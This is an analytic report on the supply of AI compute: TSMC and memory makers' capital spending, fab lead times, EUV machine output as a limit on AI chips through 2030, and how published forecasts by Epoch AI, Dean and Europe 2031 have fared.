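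Analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to rise in 2027. The consensus forecast is $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC is trying to build and equip about 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past.

The consensus implies growth of about 20%, slower than hyperscaler capex is growing. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a chip factory adds to output in every year it runs, while hyperscaler spending buys each chip only once. If TSMC's capex stayed flat, its annual output would still rise by about the same number of wafers each year. But for output to keep growing by a constant percentage, capex eventually has to grow by that percentage too.

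### Nvidia's revenue and TSMC's factories

Suppliers invest little compared with what their customers earn. Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, call this a "fab capex overhang" (a fab is a chip factory). TSMC invested about $150 billion over five years, which paid for the N5 and N3 generations and for advanced packaging. If those factories lose their value over five years, they cost $30 billion a year. Nvidia used about 20% of TSMC's capacity, so roughly $6 billion of factory value went into the chips that brought Nvidia about $200 billion of revenue in 2025. Nvidia's 2025 profit could have covered three years of TSMC's capex.

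The $6 billion leaves out much of what Nvidia pays TSMC, whose prices also cover materials, staff and profit. Nvidia accounted for 11–12% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, or about $10 billion. Even so, the gap is very large, and it has grown since. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was about 1.7 times TSMC's planned capex for the whole year.

If AI demand lasts, the industry is investing too little in factories. It has enough money to build more, but Nvidia collects most of the profit, while TSMC, the memory makers and their suppliers decide how much to build.

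### Why suppliers invest cautiously

A supplier that builds too much capacity still has to pay for the idle factory, while building too little only loses it some sales. Patel and Dean give the example of gas turbines, which many data centres use for power. In the early 2000s, when electricity demand seemed about to surge, General Electric, Siemens and others greatly expanded their factories. Demand then collapsed, and the excess capacity nearly bankrupted some of them. Patel and Dean estimate that, at ordinary margins, new factories for such equipment pay off only if AI demand lasts 10–30 years.

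Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that caution also compounds along the supply chain. AI companies know how much compute they want, Nvidia plans for somewhat less, and Nvidia's suppliers plan for even less, in some cases half. If each of four tiers builds for 10% less than its customer asks for, the last tier builds for only 66% of the original demand.

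TSMC shows a similar preference for safety when it allocates wafers. Amazon makes both an AI chip, Trainium, and a general-purpose processor, Graviton, on TSMC's N3 process. Patel says TSMC is much keener to supply wafers for Graviton, because it expects that business to grow more slowly but more steadily.

Suppliers are at risk if their biggest customers spend less. In October 2026, several AI companies were under pressure to slow their work on new models. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the broker eToro, said that if the biggest buyers held back spending because of that pressure or funding costs, "chipmakers would feel it quickly" (The Straits Times, *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter*, 2026).

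Customers can take over suppliers' investment risk by paying in advance or paying more. Patel and Dean give turbines as an example. The three largest makers expect to sell about $100 billion of turbines over five years, for roughly 100 GW of generating capacity, and their combined capex is about $5 billion a year. If AI companies paid $200 billion for the same turbines, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that capex. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data centre, so AI companies could afford even a doubling of its price.

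Customers already do some of this with chips. Nvidia's early bookings included N3 orders that it could not cancel, and it had about $90 billion of long-term contracts, according to Patel. SK Hynix's five-year agreements, which include deposits, serve the same purpose for memory.

These contracts only partly solve the problem. An agreement for three or five years covers a fraction of a factory's working life. Suppliers worry most about a collapse in AI demand, and the contracts would protect them least then because many customers would be unable to pay. Prepayment also cannot open a factory next year if construction has not started. It is therefore a good reason to expect more chips in 2029, but it does little to increase supply in 2027.

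### How long it takes to add capacity

Estimates of lead times for the same kind of factory differ by a factor of two or more, mostly because they cover different stages of the process. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, cites 1.6–2.2 years from the start of construction to production. An Epoch AI analysis based on mid-2025 figures gives four to five years because it also counts permits, other preparation and the time a new factory needs to reach good yields.

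| Step | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | about half a year | Epoch AI |
| Building a data centre | 1–2 years | Epoch AI |
| Delivery of chipmaking machines | 12–18 months | Epoch AI |
| Major upgrade of an existing fab | about 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Building a fab, from construction to production | 1.6–2.2 years | *GATE* |
| New leading-edge fab, from decision to full production | 4–5 years | Epoch AI |

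Data centres can be built much faster than the table suggests. xAI built the first part of its Colossus site in 122 days, and Patel says Amazon has built data centres in eight months. There are no comparable examples of fast construction for fabs. TSMC's first factory in Arizona took about three years to build, and US fabs took about 2.5 years on average between 2010 and 2020. TSMC's newest N3 factory in Tainan is due to open less than two years after its announcement, which would be unusually quick if the company had only just begun preparing for it when it made the announcement.

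Epoch AI argues that the growth of compute will slow because larger purchases take longer to fill. A company that needs a few thousand chips can rent them almost at once. One that needs $3 billion worth has to wait for a data centre, and at around $300 billion, existing fabs may not have enough capacity. Epoch estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they scale up in steps and wait to see what each step earns. Longer lead times therefore delay each new round of investment.

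OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Epoch estimates that longer lead times would delay this until around 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would cause a delay of only about two years. Most of the five-year delay therefore comes from the assumption that the waits accumulate. Epoch's figures are also not quite consistent. Its best guess is a year per tenfold increase, but when it considers a weaker effect, it compares four months with eight.

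Events since then support only part of the argument. The N3 and memory shortages show that long lead times limit supply. But investors have not waited for each step to pay off. Hyperscalers raised their capex by about 75% in 2026, and lenders arranged much of the debt for Anthropic's chips before its revenue surged. When investors commit to the next step before the last one is finished, lead times overlap, and the delay is closer to two years than five.

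Epoch acknowledges several other ways to shorten the delay, such as a government crash programme or applying for permits before funding is in place. Its argument applies more to a company's total compute than to its largest training run, because the company can keep expanding its training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of its chips.

### Putting a price on speed

*GATE* represents these obstacles as an adjustment cost, an extra charge that rises steeply with the speed of expansion. The full formula is:

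total cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(a × I × H ÷ Q + 1)^χ − 1]

- Q is the compute that already exists.
- H is the compute that a dollar buys when nobody is in a hurry.
- I is what the new compute would cost at that unhurried price.
- a sets how large the friction is overall.
- χ (chi) sets how steeply the cost rises with speed.

The formula is easier to read as a multiple of the unhurried price. If g is the new compute as a fraction of the existing stock (I × H ÷ Q), dividing the total cost by I gives:

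cost multiple = [(1 + a × g)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × g)

When g is close to zero, the multiple is close to 1. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2, so total cost rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment. The table below shows the multiple for a = 1, a value chosen arbitrarily for illustration.

| New compute in a year, relative to the existing stock | Cost multiple at χ = 2 | Cost multiple at χ = 3 |
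|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 100% (the stock doubles) | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 200% (the stock triples) | 2.0 | 4.3 |

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. With χ at 3, the formula implies that buyers paid more than four times the unhurried price that year. It's hard to say whether they paid anything close to that. The price of an H100e was falling, but Nvidia sold a B200 for about five times what it cost to make, and part of that margin probably reflected scarcity.

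The formula gets the direction of the effect right, but it has two weaknesses as a forecasting tool. First, it bases the extra cost on how fast the stock of chips grows, whereas manufacturers have difficulty when they must increase yearly production. A factory that makes as many chips this year as last doesn't need to expand, yet the formula still includes an extra cost for adding those chips to the stock. Second, it assumes that a high enough price always buys more compute immediately, but no price would produce a finished fab within six months.

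Even with this cost included, investing $25 trillion in AI at once is optimal in *GATE*, a result Epoch AI calls dubious. A forecaster who needs a limit for a particular year has to look at the physical inputs instead.

### Clean rooms, the limit in 2026 and 2027

A clean room is the part of a fab that holds the chipmaking machines. Stray particles can ruin a wafer, so the ventilation replaces all the air about every three seconds. Patel considers clean-room space the biggest bottleneck in chip manufacturing in 2026 and 2027, for memory as well as logic. More machines would not help much in those years, because chipmakers have nowhere to put them.

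The memory shortage goes back to a slump. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for three or four years. According to Patel, it was already clear in 2024 that AI models that reason at length would need far more memory, but prices took about a year to respond. The makers then took three to six months to start building. Construction takes two years, so large new memory fabs will not be ready before late 2027 or 2028. In the meantime, Micron has bought a Taiwanese factory that made older kinds of chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are fitting more production into existing buildings.

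Sales of upgrades fit this explanation. In the third quarter of 2026 ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, earned €3.29 billion from servicing and improving machines that customers already own. That was about €400 million more than it had forecast, largely because customers wanted to make their existing machines faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Chipmakers would buy upgrades if they had no room for another machine, but they would also buy them if they couldn't get a new machine quickly enough.

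Elon Musk has proposed a much larger expansion, with a single factory that would process a million wafers a month. Patel says no company has a fab of that size. He thinks Musk could probably build the clean room in a year or two, but doubts Musk could quickly develop the manufacturing process, which depends on knowledge that TSMC, Samsung and Intel have built up over decades.

The 20 or so factories that TSMC is building should ease the shortage of space, but they will all need machines at around the same time. Based on the figures in the next section, a factory that processes 30,000 N3 wafers a month would need about 12 EUV machines. Twenty such factories would need about 240, which is more than three years of ASML's current output. Some of the factories surely have other purposes, so the true number is lower, but EUV machines could plausibly become the bottleneck soon after the buildings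 open.

### How much compute EUV machines allow

An EUV machine prints one layer of a chip's pattern across a wafer at a time, and each such exposure is a pass. An N3 wafer has about 70 patterned layers. Older machines can print most of them, but about 20 need EUV. The number of machines therefore limits how many wafers the world can make, and so how many AI chips:

wafers per year = machines × wafers per hour × hours in a year × uptime ÷ EUV passes per wafer

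Patel applies this to a gigawatt of data-centre capacity that uses Nvidia's Rubin chips.

1. A gigawatt needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
2. The N3 wafers take 55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million EUV passes. The N5 and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. One machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, which gives 75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = about 590,000 passes a year.
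4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5.

3.5 EUV machines can supply chips for one gigawatt of new data centres every year. Patel puts their price at about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre. ASML's sales suggest that the machines are even cheaper, since its revenue from 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026 was $4.59 billion, or $270 million each. Paying twice as much to get the machines sooner would raise the cost of a gigawatt by only 2–3%, even if customers recovered the whole extra cost in one year.

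#### From machines to gigawatts

Patel estimated that chipmakers had 250–300 EUV machines at the start of 2026. He expected ASML to make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. The table below starts from 275 machines and fills in production for 2028 and 2029. New machines count for half in the year they arrive, because deliveries are spread throughout the year.

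| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | 70 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 100 |
| Average number in use | 310 | 385 | 470 | 560 | 655 |
| New AI capacity if AI took all of it (GW) | 89 | 110 | 134 | 160 | 187 |

With all 700 machines in use, the limit is about 200 GW a year. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to build a gigawatt a week by then, about a quarter of that limit.

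Europe 2031, a scenario published in 2026 about Europe's position in AI, assumes about 700 lithography machines by 2031 and calculates that they could produce chips for a total of 780–870 GW from 2026 onwards. If only half of their capacity goes to AI, the limit is 390–430 GW, slightly above the scenario's own forecast. The figures in the table add up to about 680 GW for 2026–2030, or 880 GW with 2031 included, so the scenario's range is plausible if it counts part of the last year.

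EUV lithography machines are unlikely to have limited AI chip production in 2026. Europe 2031 puts the world's AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of that year, growing about 2.2-fold annually. That growth would add about 36 GW in 2026, while the machines could have supported 89 GW. Phones and PCs use much of the rest, but AI companies can outbid the makers of those devices. Patel expects EUV machines to become the bottleneck in 2028 or 2029.

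#### ASML's plans

The forecast of 100 machines a year by 2030 already looks too low. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027, with a possible further 30% in 2028. Starting from 70 EUV machines, those increases would give 91 in 2027 and 118 in 2028. Tom's Hardware adds that some customers want to place orders for 2030 and that ASML is considering further expansion.

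Such growth would be much faster than in the past. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an early attempt at this kind of calculation, ASML expected to ship 55 EUV machines in 2022. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 68, which is about a quarter more than the figure for four years earlier.

Faster production also raises the total only slowly. If ASML makes 118 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, chipmakers will have about 790 at the end of 2030, only 12% more than under Patel's forecast. Machines last many years, so those already in use make up a large part of the total. The estimate for 2030 is therefore fairly robust to errors about ASML's output, but not to errors about the speed of each machine.

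Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects demand for its machines to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, but the statement it quotes from ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, is about demand for chipmakers' products. Fouquet said that chipmakers expect this demand to outpace supply through at least 2028 and are speeding up their building plans as a result. This is good evidence that machine orders will keep growing, but it doesn't show that chipmakers with finished clean rooms are waiting for machines.

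#### How reliable the calculation is

The machines' speed is the least certain number. Patel uses 75 wafers an hour, while *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses about 160. The higher figure is probably a rated speed, and machines often run slower than that because factories expose each wafer to more light than the rating assumes. At 160 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need 1.6 machines, and 700 machines could support about 440 GW a year.

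The 2023 calculation still gives a similar number of wafers. It assumed about 150 EUV machines in 2022 and estimated that half of them could produce about 2 million wafers a year for AI chips. With Patel's figures for speed, uptime and passes per wafer (20), the same 75 machines would produce 2.2 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but at 160 wafers an hour they would produce about 4.7 million, unless they were idle much of the time or each wafer needed many more passes.

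Patel also says he leaves out future speed improvements to keep the calculation simple. EUV machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models, and ASML aims to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. If speed improved by 5% a year, the machines in use in 2030 could support about 20% more than the table shows, provided the older ones were upgraded too.

#### Testing a 2.5-fold growth rate

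The calculation can check the trend used in the capex test, in which the compute added each year starts at 13 million H100e in 2025 and grows 2.5-fold annually. A Rubin chip provides about six H100e and needs about 3 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of Rubins is about 2 million H100e. The table assumes that compute per EUV pass grows 1.35-fold a year after 2027, which is Dean's rate for silicon area.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
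|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added (million H100e) | 81 | 203 | 508 | 1,270 |
| Equivalent in Rubin chips (GW) | 41 | 75 | 139 | 258 |
| Share of all EUV capacity needed | 37% | 56% | 87% | 138% |

The AI compute trend becomes impossible in 2030, even if AI chips get all of the world's EUV capacity. It is already doubtful in 2029, when it would leave only an eighth of that capacity for other products. If EUV machines ran twice as fast as Patel assumes, AI's share of capacity would be half as large, and the trend would fail about a year later. Funding would fall short sooner, since the trend would cost more than twice the expected hyperscaler capex in 2028.

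These limits apply to the world's total, so a company can grow its compute faster than the total by raising its share of the chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is possible to train a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, which is ten times what is needed to continue the current growth in training compute.

We can use the same figures to estimate roughly whether TSMC is investing enough. About two of the 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt print logic wafers, and together those two cost roughly $700 million. Patel puts EUV at about 28% of the cost of an N3 wafer. If EUV is also 28% of the cost of a fab, the logic fabs that supply one gigawatt a year cost about $2.5 billion. TSMC's 2026 capex could then add at most 25 GW of yearly output, if all of it went into such fabs. The trend requires 34 GW more in 2028 than in 2027, and 64 GW more in 2029. AI companies can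 make up some of the difference with a one-time shift of wafers from phones.

This estimate could easily be wrong by half, because a wafer's cost also includes chemicals, electricity and staff. But like the EUV calculation, it indicates that suppliers are preparing for growth well below 2.5-fold a year.

#### Ways around an EUV shortage

Chipmakers could fall back on older factories. TSMC's 7-nanometre lines made Nvidia's A100 in 2020, and lines of that class can use older lithography that doesn't need EUV. In his interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel suggests that about as many 7-nanometre wafers are available as 3-nanometre ones. He points out that the A100 runs 16-bit calculations at about a third of the speed of Nvidia's B100, which might make it a tolerable substitute.

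Dylan Patel replies that raw speed understates the difference between weaker and stronger chips. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves at least ten times more slowly between the chips in a rack than within a chip, and ten times more slowly again between racks. Weaker chips have to exchange more data, so they lose more time. When serving one large model at high speed, Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as the H100 generation.

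His example also partly supports the other side, because both generations use N5-class wafers. The 20-fold gap therefore comes from design and networking, and engineers could carry some of those improvements over to a new 7-nanometre chip. Patel accepts this, and also that the older lines might come back into use if compute became valuable enough. The older lines are best seen as an expensive reserve, so the EUV limit is less strict than it appears in the table.

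A new memory design could also save EUV capacity. Manufacturers hope to build ordinary memory in vertical layers on a single wafer, which would yield many more bits from each EUV pass. They expect to do this at the end of the decade or early in the next, too late to matter much for a 2030 forecast. Some companies are developing particle accelerators as a light source, but Patel thinks a simple, easily scaled replacement for EUV is very unlikely. He expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make them in large numbers.

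### Skilled staff

Production of EUV machines grows slowly partly because few people know how to make them. Each machine has four main parts. A subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, in which a laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times to make it give off extreme ultraviolet light. A site in Connecticut makes the stage that carries the mask, and European factories make the optics and the stage that carries the wafer. The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration of gravity, and successive layers have to line up to within about three nanometres.

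The optics come mainly from the German company Zeiss. Patel says each machine has about 18 specially shaped mirrors, so making 70 machines a year takes about 1,260 mirrors. He guesses fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do this work. After assembling each machine in the Netherlands, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer and puts it back together, which takes many months. ASML could pay for more buildings within a year or two, but training people for this work would take longer.

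In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt identify skilled labour as the main bottleneck to growth in chip manufacturing over the next decade. They conclude that manufacturing capacity alone is unlikely to provide more than 10^36 operations of cumulative compute by 2034. They think this makes some early scenarios for transformative AI less likely, although a large expansion of today's output remains plausible.

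Their limit is too high to rule out any of the projections discussed here if it counts raw operations. An H100 running for a full year performs about 3 × 10^22 operations. If the world's stock of about 20 million H100e grew 2.5-fold every year from 2025 to 2034 and ran constantly, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^33 operations, or 1/400 of the limit. The limit would be closer to the projections if it counted better algorithms as additional compute, as some forecasts do. The finding that people limit expansion is more useful than the figure itself, and it fits Patel's description of Zeiss.

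Data centres need many more workers, but with more common skills than Zeiss's mirror makers, whom the company can't recruit from another industry. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has more than 5,000 workers building 1.2 GW. Patel and Dean calculate that building 100 GW at that rate would take about 417,000 people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. An electrician can move from an office block to a data centre in a week, so the industry could probably attract enough workers with higher pay, at least for a few years.

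AI itself might eventually ease the shortage of expertise. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* estimates that output of advanced chips grows about 14% a year, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work, would raise this to only 17–18%. Its author, who has spent more than three years building AI systems for chip factories, calls the AGI forecast a guess and is much less confident about what such an AI could do than about the existing bottlenecks.

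The 14% growth figure covers all advanced chips. Sales of AI chips have grown much faster because manufacturers have shifted wafers, memory and factory space to them from phones and PCs. Once nearly all capacity goes to AI chips, their production can grow only as fast as total capacity. Suppose that capacity grows 14–20% a year, where 20% is roughly the growth in EUV machines, and compute per wafer grows 1.35-fold a year. Yearly additions of compute would then grow about 1.5- to 1.6-fold, compared with 2.5-fold in recent years.

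## Published projections and how they have fared

Enough has happened since 2024 to judge three published projections of AI compute, at least in part. In 2024, Epoch AI studied how large a single training run could be by 2030. In April 2025, Dean forecast chip production through 2027. In June 2026, Juijn, van Baarsen, Dada and colleagues published a forecast up to 2031 as part of the Europe 2031 scenario.

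| | Epoch AI, 2024 | Dean, 2025 | Europe 2031, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 20–400 million H100e for one training run in 2030 | 100 million H100e in the world by the end of 2027 | about 370 GW in the world by 2031 |
| Inputs checked | Power, packaging, HBM | Packaging, HBM, logic wafers | EUV machines |
| Expected to run out first | Power, then packaging and HBM | Packaging and HBM | EUV machines |
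| Capex test | None | Cost calculated but not used as a limit | None |

### Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling to 2030

In 2024 the compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a training run in 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI looked for constraints that would prevent this and estimated how large a run each would allow.

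| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at sites across the United States | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| AI chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits how many training steps fit into a run of a few months, because the steps must happen in sequence and each takes a minimum time. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first obstacle to anything larger, followed by chips. At the time, packaging and HBM were limiting chip production.

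#### Why the range for chips is so wide

Epoch's highest estimate for chips is 20 times its lowest. A factor of four comes from the share of the world's supply that one developer could use, which Epoch put at 10–40%. Epoch arrived at such a share for electricity by guessing that the largest company would have about 33% of the power capacity for AI and could devote 80% of that to a single run, which is 26% of the total.

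The remaining factor of five comes from the world's supply, if the low share is paired with the low supply and the high share with the high supply. If 20 million H100e is 10% of the world total, that total is 200 million. If 400 million is 40%, the total is one billion. A modest disagreement about growth is enough to produce this gap, since compute that grows 2.1-fold a year for six years ends up about five times as large as compute that grows 1.6-fold a year.

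The largest possible run varies even more, by a factor of 50, presumably because Epoch also assumed that a run could last from two to nine months.

The main conclusion depends little on which figure in this range is correct. Epoch's central estimate of 100 million H100e would allow a run of 9 × 10^29 operations. The run of 2 × 10^29 would need proportionally fewer, about 22 million, which is close to the bottom of the range.

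#### What has happened since

The low estimate of supply now looks too pessimistic. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, counting chips sold. If factories added 33 million in 2026, as the recent trend implies, and the same number each year through 2030, the total would reach about 185 million.

The assumed share looks too optimistic. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 11–15% of the world's operating AI compute for everything it did, including serving users. Its share is rising slowly. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 GW would mean growing 2.5-fold a year. If the world's capacity grows 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI's share will rise by less than a third in two years.

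Epoch's least accurate projection was for electricity. Its central estimate had US data-centre capacity growing 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. It expected uses other than AI to need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. But the world already had about 30 GW of AI data-centre capacity at the start of 2026, according to Europe 2031. Even if only 70% of that was in the United States, the country had 21 GW, and growth of 2.2-fold a year would take it past 30 GW around the middle of 2026.

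The 15% growth rate came from utilities' expansion plans and from forecasts by Goldman Sachs and others. For example, Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia, was planning for growth of 10–15% a year. Epoch acknowledged that such plans show what suppliers expect to build, which may be less than they could build, and called its estimate "arguably conservative".

Its ranking of the constraints has done better so far. CNAS found that power was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025, and that chip production became the tighter limit in 2026. The ranking was for 2030, though, and opinions about that year have changed. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (March 2026), Patel expected ASML to be the main constraint by 2030 and did not think power in the United States would be a problem.

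Epoch did not examine willingness to invest, except to note that developers would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. A capex test would have narrowed the range considerably. If an H100e costs $22,000 in 2026 and its price falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, it will cost about $7,700 in 2030. At that price, 22 million H100e cost $170 billion, 100 million cost $770 billion and 400 million cost $3.1 trillion. A developer would use the chips for other work after the training run, but it would still have to buy them or rent them from someone who had. No single company could plausibly buy the number of chips at the top of the range, even if factories could make them.

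### The AI 2027 supply forecast

Dean had supplier plans that pointed to a slowdown. Packaging and HBM capacity had each grown about 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand packaging only 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix expected HBM demand to grow at the same rate. Dean thought both would double their output each year, but then lowered the estimate to account for harder manufacturing, which left projected chip production growing 1.65-fold a year.

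For logic wafers, he estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 production in 2023. From this he calculated that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of those lines' existing capacity by 2027. He concluded that wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chips over the next three years. After 2027, he expected wafer supply to slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

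| | Dean's assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in CoWoS capacity, 2025 | 2-fold, before the reduction | about 2.1-fold |
| Growth in CoWoS capacity, 2026 | 2-fold, before the reduction | about 1.6-fold (estimate) |
| Growth in HBM supply, 2025 | 2-fold, before the reduction | 1.9-fold, in dollars |
| AI's share of N5 and N3 wafers, 2025 | up to 12% | 10–12% |

Packaging and memory grew almost exactly as fast in 2025 as Dean had expected. TSMC's plan for packaging in 2026 was more accurate than his more optimistic figure. The wafer shortage may be part of the reason, since TSMC plans its packaging around its wafer supply.

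#### The wrong bottleneck

Less than a year after Dean's forecast, Chiam and colleagues called N3 wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI chips. Yet Dean's figures for AI's share of the wafers, 3% in 2023 and doubling every year, imply 12% in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's later estimate.

Dean mistakenly treated N5 and N3 wafers as a single supply, although he expected Nvidia to move from N5 to N3 with Rubin. The combined supply would have been sufficient. If the lines were 70% full in 2023, AI's use doubled each year, and both capacity and wafer demand from phones and PCs grew by 15% a year (Dean's rate for capacity), the lines would have been 83% full in 2026 and 94% full in 2027. But AI chips moved to N3 simultaneously, which put AI on course to use almost 60% of N3 capacity in 2026, partly because of server processors and networking chips, which Dean did not count.

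#### The total

Dean's forecast was too low, which is the opposite of the error an overlooked bottleneck should cause. The table compares the forecast with Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and with the 2026 figure implied by 2.5-fold growth in yearly additions.

| Million H100e | Dean | Epoch AI estimate or trend |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 | 11 | 13 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Added in 2026 | 25 | 33 |
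| Stock at the end of 2026 | 40 | 53 |

His projection for the compute added in 2025 was about 15% too low, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. If the trend holds, his projection for 2026 will be about a quarter too low.

The error looks larger when measured by growth rates. The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Mreža's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, while Dean forecast 2.25-fold. But he started from a higher figure, 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch's estimate that the stock tripled in 2025 implies less than 7 million. His figure of 1.65-fold growth in chip production covers only silicon, so it should be compared with the 1.85-fold growth that the measured trend implies.

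Dean's deduction for harder manufacturing probably explains most of the shortfall. It lowers the projected annual growth in added compute from 2.7-fold to 2.2-fold. Without it, chip production would double each year and added compute would grow slightly faster than the measured rate. TSMC reports a high yield on its largest packages, which gives little sign so far of losses from harder manufacturing.

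The wafer shortage could still bring 2027 closer to Dean's forecast. The 60 million H100e he expects to be added that year would be 1.8 times the 33 million that the trend gives for 2026. Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its revenue to grow 70% in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, with memory shortages limiting its expansion. If compute per dollar improves 1.3-fold, Nvidia would sell 2.2 times as much compute. Its forecast is informative because it knows how many wafers and how much memory it has secured, but some of the extra revenue may come from higher prices. Dean's 60 million looks well within reach despite his mistake about wafers.

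### Europe 2031 and the revised AI Futures forecast

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also extended its April 2025 forecast beyond 2027 and estimated that the world would have 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the slowdown Dean expected after 2027. In his table, AI data centres reach 62 GW at the end of 2027, of which 33 GW is new that year. If yearly additions then grew only 1.25-fold a year, in line with chip production, the total in 2030 would be about 220 GW.

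Juijn and colleagues expected slower growth than the 435 GW figure implied, "in line with" work that the AI Futures Project had not yet published. They gave no number for that revision, but in an earlier draft of their forecast they put it at 300 GW by 2030. In the draft, they extended the revised forecast to 2031 by fitting a logistic curve, which grows quickly at first and then levels off. This gave 373 GW, the same total as in the published version.

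The published page describes growth slowing from 3.4-fold a year in the past to about 2.2-fold in 2026 and 1.25-fold by 2031. The 2031 figure probably comes from the fitted curve, since 373 GW is 1.24 times 300 GW. It therefore adds little independent evidence that growth will slow that much.

The revision is larger than the fall from 435 GW to 300 GW suggests. Dean forecast 15 GW for the end of 2025, so reaching 435 GW would have required almost 2-fold annual growth. The actual starting point was about 30 GW, from which reaching 300 GW requires only 1.6-fold annual growth. Dean's 2025 forecast was nearly right in H100e but too low in gigawatts, because it assumed that each H100e would need about half as much power as it does on these estimates. Some of the difference may also arise because the two sources count different parts of a data centre.

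#### Which checks support these totals

Europe 2031 compares its total with the number of EUV machines. Juijn and colleagues mention packaging and HBM as further limits but do not calculate either. The EUV check compares totals for the whole period, which is less strict than checking against the output possible in each year.

They attribute the coming slowdown mainly to a shortage of EUV machines and describe it as a continuation of the slowdown already visible. The two slowdowns probably have different causes. The existing machines could have supplied more than twice the chips that AI data centres were adding in 2026, so a shortage of machines can't explain why growth had already fallen to 2.2-fold.

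There is no capex test on the page, but it is easy to add one. The buildout for Anthropic cost about $45 billion per gigawatt of chips, or about $35 billion per gigawatt of total data-centre capacity. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so a falling cost per H100e need not make a gigawatt cheaper. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, the three totals would cost:

| Forecast | New capacity | Total cost | Average per year |
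|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 (435 GW in 2030) | 405 GW | $14–18tn | $2.8–3.6tn |
| AI Futures Project, revised (300 GW in 2030) | 270 GW | $9–12tn | $1.9–2.4tn |
| Europe 2031 (373 GW in 2031) | 343 GW | $12–15tn | $2.0–2.6tn |

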